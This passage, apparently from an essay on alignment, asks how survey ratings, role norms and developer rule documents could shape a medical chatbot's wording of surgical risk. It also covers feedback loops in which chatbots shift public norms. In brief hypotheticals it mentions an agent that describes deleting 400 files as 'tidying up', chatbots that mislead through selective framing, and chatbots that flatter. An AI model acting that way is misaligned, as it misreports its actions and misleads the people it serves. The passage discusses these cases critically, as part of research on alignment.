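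A function of this kind can't guide the medical chatbot's choice of wording, because the chatbot earns the same payoff whichever sentence it uses. Counting the patient's outcome as the payoff would bring back the risk of steering her. The developer could instead add a term for how appropriate people find each action, as Krupka and Weber do for human players. The function would then take wording into account without requiring the developer to decide what is best for the patient.

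### Asking people what an AI system should do

The ratings for such a term can't simply come from studies of people, because a norm may depend on who is acting. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) tested this with 2,658 people, using Krupka and Weber's method. In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the UK rated every way of dividing £10 in a dictator game. Half read that a person had decided, and half read that a person had delegated the decision to a language model. The table shows how the average rating, on a scale from −1 to 1, differed when the language model decided.

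| Amount given | £0 | £2 | £4 | £5 | £6 | £8 | £10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in rating | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.21 | −0.20 | −0.12 | −0.06 | +0.07 |

The last two differences could be due to chance. The equal split was rated the most appropriate choice in both groups, but people rated it and every less generous split lower when the split came from a language model.

Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people expect fairer offers from language models. Their figures fit at least as well with another reading, that people may instead have disliked the delegation itself, because even the rating for an equal split fell. It fell by more than the rating for giving nothing, and in Krupka and Weber's utility function, only the gap between two ratings affects a choice. An agent that followed these ratings would therefore have slightly less reason to share than a human dictator, by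 under 30 cents at the weights Krupka and Weber estimated. The narrower gap may not mean much, though, because giving nothing probably rated so badly already that it had little room to fall.

In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans judged how appropriate it was to reject offers in an ultimatum game. They found a language model's rejections about as appropriate as a person's. When a language model made the offer, they found it no more appropriate to reject a stingy offer than if a person had made it, but more appropriate to reject one that gave away over half. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people don't want a system to be too generous with the money of the person it represents.

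These ratings may not predict behaviour. The paper cites a 2025 experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people rejected low offers more often, and high offers less often, when the offers came from an AI system rather than a person.

Neither experiment varied the wording of an offer, but the method would extend easily to the operation. Researchers could ask people how appropriate it is for a surgeon, and for a chatbot, to give only the survival figure, only the number of deaths, or both in either order. They should also ask about telling the patient to ask her surgeon. If people object to a chatbot delivering this news at all, they would rate every wording low, and a developer who only looked for the highest-rated wording would miss the objection. Many people misunderstood Krupka and Weber's task in the comparison by Huffman and colleagues, so a plain question about appropriateness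 might work better than paying people to guess what others will say.

### From ratings to roles and reasons

A survey shows what people approve of but not why, so it doesn't help much with cases it didn't cover. Tan and colleagues would start from a system's role. They argue that developers already do this without saying so, because raters usually judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they personally like it. If a rater says the survival sentence informs patients well, she could be mistaken in a way that she couldn't be about liking it, so a developer who treats her answer as evidence about a standard has grounds to correct it.

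They suggest that a good general-purpose assistant has four traits. It doesn't presume to know what a person wants. It recognises that some choices are hard, and helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is best. It respects the values behind a request and doesn't manipulate them. It also respects other people, and may refuse to help harm them. In the case of the operation, such an assistant would give both figures, leave the decision to the patient, and perhaps first ask how much detail she wants.

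The role of assistant is not precisely defined. A hospital that earns money from surgery and a patient who fears surgery might both say they want a good assistant, but disagree about what a good assistant would say. Tan and colleagues leave it to society to set the standard. Their paper makes an argument and proposes a research agenda, but they did not build or test a system.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes capturing the reasons with "thick" models of value, which record what a value is for and how it relates to other values, as well as which option it favours. (Zhi-Xuan is also an author of the paper on roles, cited there as Tan, so the two proposals are not independent.) The paper notes that when two values such as honesty and tact conflict, people can sometimes find a broader one, such as respect for the person they are talking to, that explains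 when each should come first. The medical chatbot needs something close to this.

The main example is an existing method called moral graph elicitation. A language model interviews people about how a chatbot should answer a difficult request, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply. Some who first wanted to quote the Bible ended up caring whether the girl had trusted mentors to consult. Participants then judge whether moving from one value to another would make a person wiser in a particular situation. An algorithm combines these judgements to find the values the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

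That is encouraging evidence that people accept the process, but it doesn't show that a chatbot trained on the result would word things better. The method doesn't cover turning the winning values into replies. The interviewer is also a language model, and the wording of its questions might affect the results. The same person might express different values when asked "What would help her feel supported?" than when asked "What does she need to know?" Researchers could test this by rewording the questions and seeing whether the same values win.

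This approach also has a drawback for preferences about style. Edelman and colleagues want to separate values from other signals, including tastes, fads and addictions. They describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Much of what people like about wording is taste, such as which of two poems about a goldfish is funnier, so a developer who kept only the values would need another source for those tastes.

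In *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) compare reward scores to contracts. No contract can cover every situation, so people rely on shared norms to fill the gaps. A reward model trained on a finite set of comparisons has the same kind of gaps. The researchers think developers have neglected "contextual rules", conventions that have little to do with the main task but affect how people receive the result, such as which jokes suit which audience. Several teams have collected datasets of such norms, but few have studied whether training on them improves alignment.

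People convey norms through faces, gestures and tone of voice. A surgeon can say "10 in 100 die" gently, watch how the patient reacts, and add something if the patient looks frightened. A text-only chatbot has to do all of this with words, so the best sentence for a surgeon may not be the best one for a chatbot.

### Rules that developers have written down

Developers already put some of these norms in writing. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, although Anthropic notes that some specialised models don't fully fit it. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude not to tell lies, including the white lies that many people consider polite, and not to create false impressions through technically true statements, deceptive framing or selective emphasis. Claude may still choose what to emphasise and frame things compassionately,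 as long as this doesn't mislead anyone. Anthropic also tells it not to flatter people.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI tells its models not to flatter users or simply agree with them, and not to mislead them by withholding information that would change their understanding. It also says that the facts in an answer to an objective question shouldn't depend on how the user phrased it. This amounts to description invariance for the content of an answer but not for its tone. The patient who asks about her chances of surviving the operation and the one who asks how likely it is to kill her should get the same figures, but the chatbot may acknowledge the second patient's fear.

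Under either document, giving only the survival figure would be hard to defend if the omission changed how a patient understood her risk. Giving both the survival and mortality figures would be safe, with the more reassuring one first if that helps her take in the other. An agent that called the deletion of 400 files "tidying up" would clearly break the rules. Anthropic also treats it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them. This test is similar to asking whether a wording would still work on a person who knew why the system chose it.

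Edelman and colleagues object to relying on text like this. In their example, a chatbot has instructions to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The chatbot could give the answers, refuse, or explain the ideas without solving the problems, and the instruction to be helpful doesn't specify which. If developers respond to each failure by adding another principle, they can't predict how it will interact with the existing ones.

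The objection is strongest against short lists of principles. Anthropic's document is long and explains many of its reasons, which gives a model more guidance in new cases. But the explanations are also text, and a developer still can't prove that a model will apply them consistently. Models may also struggle to follow an instruction about framing, as small models did when Hwang and colleagues told them to judge objectively. Training on a document may work better than a prompt, though. To find out, researchers could compare a model's answers to pairs of equivalent questions before and after training it on the rules.

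### Whose norms, and what if they are unjust?

A company that writes the rules for how its chatbot speaks to millions of people exercises a kind of authority. A Lawfare article about Anthropic's document raises the question of where the power to grant such a text constitutional authority comes from. Surveys and moral graphs spread the authority more widely, but only among the people researchers ask. Niszczota and Antoniou surveyed people in two rich Western countries. Stańczak and colleagues cite evidence that existing models mostly reflect Western values, and imagine a chatbot recommending a bar to someone in a place where alcohol is forbidden.

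Tan and colleagues reply that developers don't have to count everyone's judgement equally. When most raters don't notice a certain kind of harm, developers can give more weight to the people it affects, who tend to know more about it. For surgical risks, these would be patients who have faced the decision, including some who refused the operation, and, where possible, the families of some who died. Otherwise, patients who survived and were glad of the surgery might dominate the sample.

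People may still disagree about which norms to follow. Tan and colleagues suggest using norms that the people affected would agree to if they negotiated. Nobody has to actually negotiate, but a developer or its model has to guess what they would agree to. Tan and colleagues also suggest that where a system affects hardly anyone but its user, people who disagree can each have a system that follows their own norms. This suits wording better, because one patient can ask for blunt figures and another for a gentle explanation without either losing anything by the other's choice. It doesn't work for an agent that deletes shared files, because colleagues who never saw the agent's request may lose their work.

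Widely shared norms can also be unjust. Most raters would probably find "Girls do as well as boys" appropriate, even though the experiment by Holmes and colleagues suggests that it leads readers to think boys are naturally better at maths. A target built from approval ratings would reproduce that wording. Strictly enforcing a norm can be unjust too. Edelman and colleagues describe AI moderators that follow a rule against slurs and ban members of a minority who are reclaiming one.

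They and Tan and colleagues would both require a norm to have reasons that people can accept, beyond its popularity. This could rule out the sentence about girls and boys, since "girls and boys do equally well" gives the same information without the implication. Someone has to judge the reasons, so measurement alone can't determine a norm-based target. A target based on preferences has even more trouble excluding popular wording that lacks good reasons. A preference needs no justification, so a developer who aims only to satisfy preferences has no grounds for rejecting a popular one.

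### When people privately disagree with the norm

Suppose 70 of 100 patients would rather hear both figures, but 80 believe that most people consider it kinder to mention only survival. A survey that pays them to guess the most common answer would show a norm of giving only the survival figure. Asking each patient what she thinks is right would give the opposite result. A developer who ran only the first survey would train a chatbot to follow a norm that most patients privately reject but wrongly believe the others hold.

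Personal norms had more influence than injunctive norms in the anonymous economic experiments, and most conversations with a chatbot are private too, which is a reason to give more weight to what the user herself thinks is right. If she asks the chatbot to draft a message telling her family about the operation, they will read it too, so their expectations matter more.

Role norms can combine shared norms with individual preferences by treating the shared norm as a default that the user can change. If a patient says she doesn't want numbers, the system can leave them out. But a user might also ask the system to tell her only that she is right, and a good assistant would not simply comply. So the role also has to limit what users can change, and people's private views about those limits will differ too.

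### When AI systems change the norms they learn

A norm that developers measure today may be out of date by the time a model is in use. Stańczak and colleagues give the example of remote work, which many employers considered unprofessional before the COVID-19 pandemic and now accept. A model trained mainly on older text could pass on the old attitude. The researchers call for methods that let models adapt as norms change.

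Keeping up with changing norms is harder when the models cause the change. Suppose that 60% of people think it proper to mention only the survival figure, and a developer trains a chatbot on comparisons that split the same way. With the drift penalty at 0.1 and a starting model that used both wordings equally often, the chatbot mentions only survival about 98% of the time. If a quarter of what people hear about surgical risks comes from such chatbots, and the rest mentions only survival 60% of the time, people hear the survival figure alone about 70% of the time. If their sense of what is proper follows what they hear, 70% will approve of that wording in the next survey, and 77% in the one after that.

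These numbers are invented, and people may resist the change or never notice it. But each survey would be accurate, and no one would have decided that patients should hear less about the risk of dying. Updating the chatbot more often would solve the problem with remote work and make this one worse. Tan and colleagues see a similar difficulty with preferences that change under a system's influence, and acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

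Developers could at least detect the loop by comparing people who often use chatbots with people who rarely do, though the two groups differ in other ways. A randomised trial would be better. Researchers could randomly give people either a chatbot that mentions only survival or one that gives both figures, then ask them a few months later what a doctor ought to say.

If the groups differ, the developer still has to decide which norm to use. Edelman and colleagues suggest counting a change as an improvement if the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one. By that test, moving from the survival figure alone to both figures is an improvement because it adds missing information, and moving back is not, no matter how many people have come to approve of it. The test doesn't help when neither wording leaves anything out, such as when a chatbot gives both figures and has to choose which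 to mention first.
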